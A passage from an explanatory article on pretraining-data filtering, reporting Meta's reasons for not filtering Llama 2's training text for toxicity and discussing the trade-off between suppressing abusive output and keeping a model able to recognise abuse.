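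Meta weighed these considerations in 2023 for Llama 2, a general model it released for download. It left out websites known to contain a lot of personal information, but did not filter the pretraining text for toxicity. Meta explained in the accompanying paper that it wanted the model to be useful for more tasks, including hate speech classification, and to avoid accidentally erasing some demographic groups through excessive cleaning. It also expected that without this filtering the model would need fewer examples in later safety training. Maini's ablation gives some support to the last reason.

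Meta's first reason applies to anyone who publishes a general model, because the moderation company may be among those who download it. A developer who can't predict the uses could filter strictly for weapons and lightly for toxicity, then rely on added text and post-training to keep the model's output civil. Nobody has yet tested that whole combination on a large model. Before release, the developer would have to check both whether the model produces abuse and whether it can still recognise it. Most of the experiments on cleaner training text measured only whether the model produces abuse.
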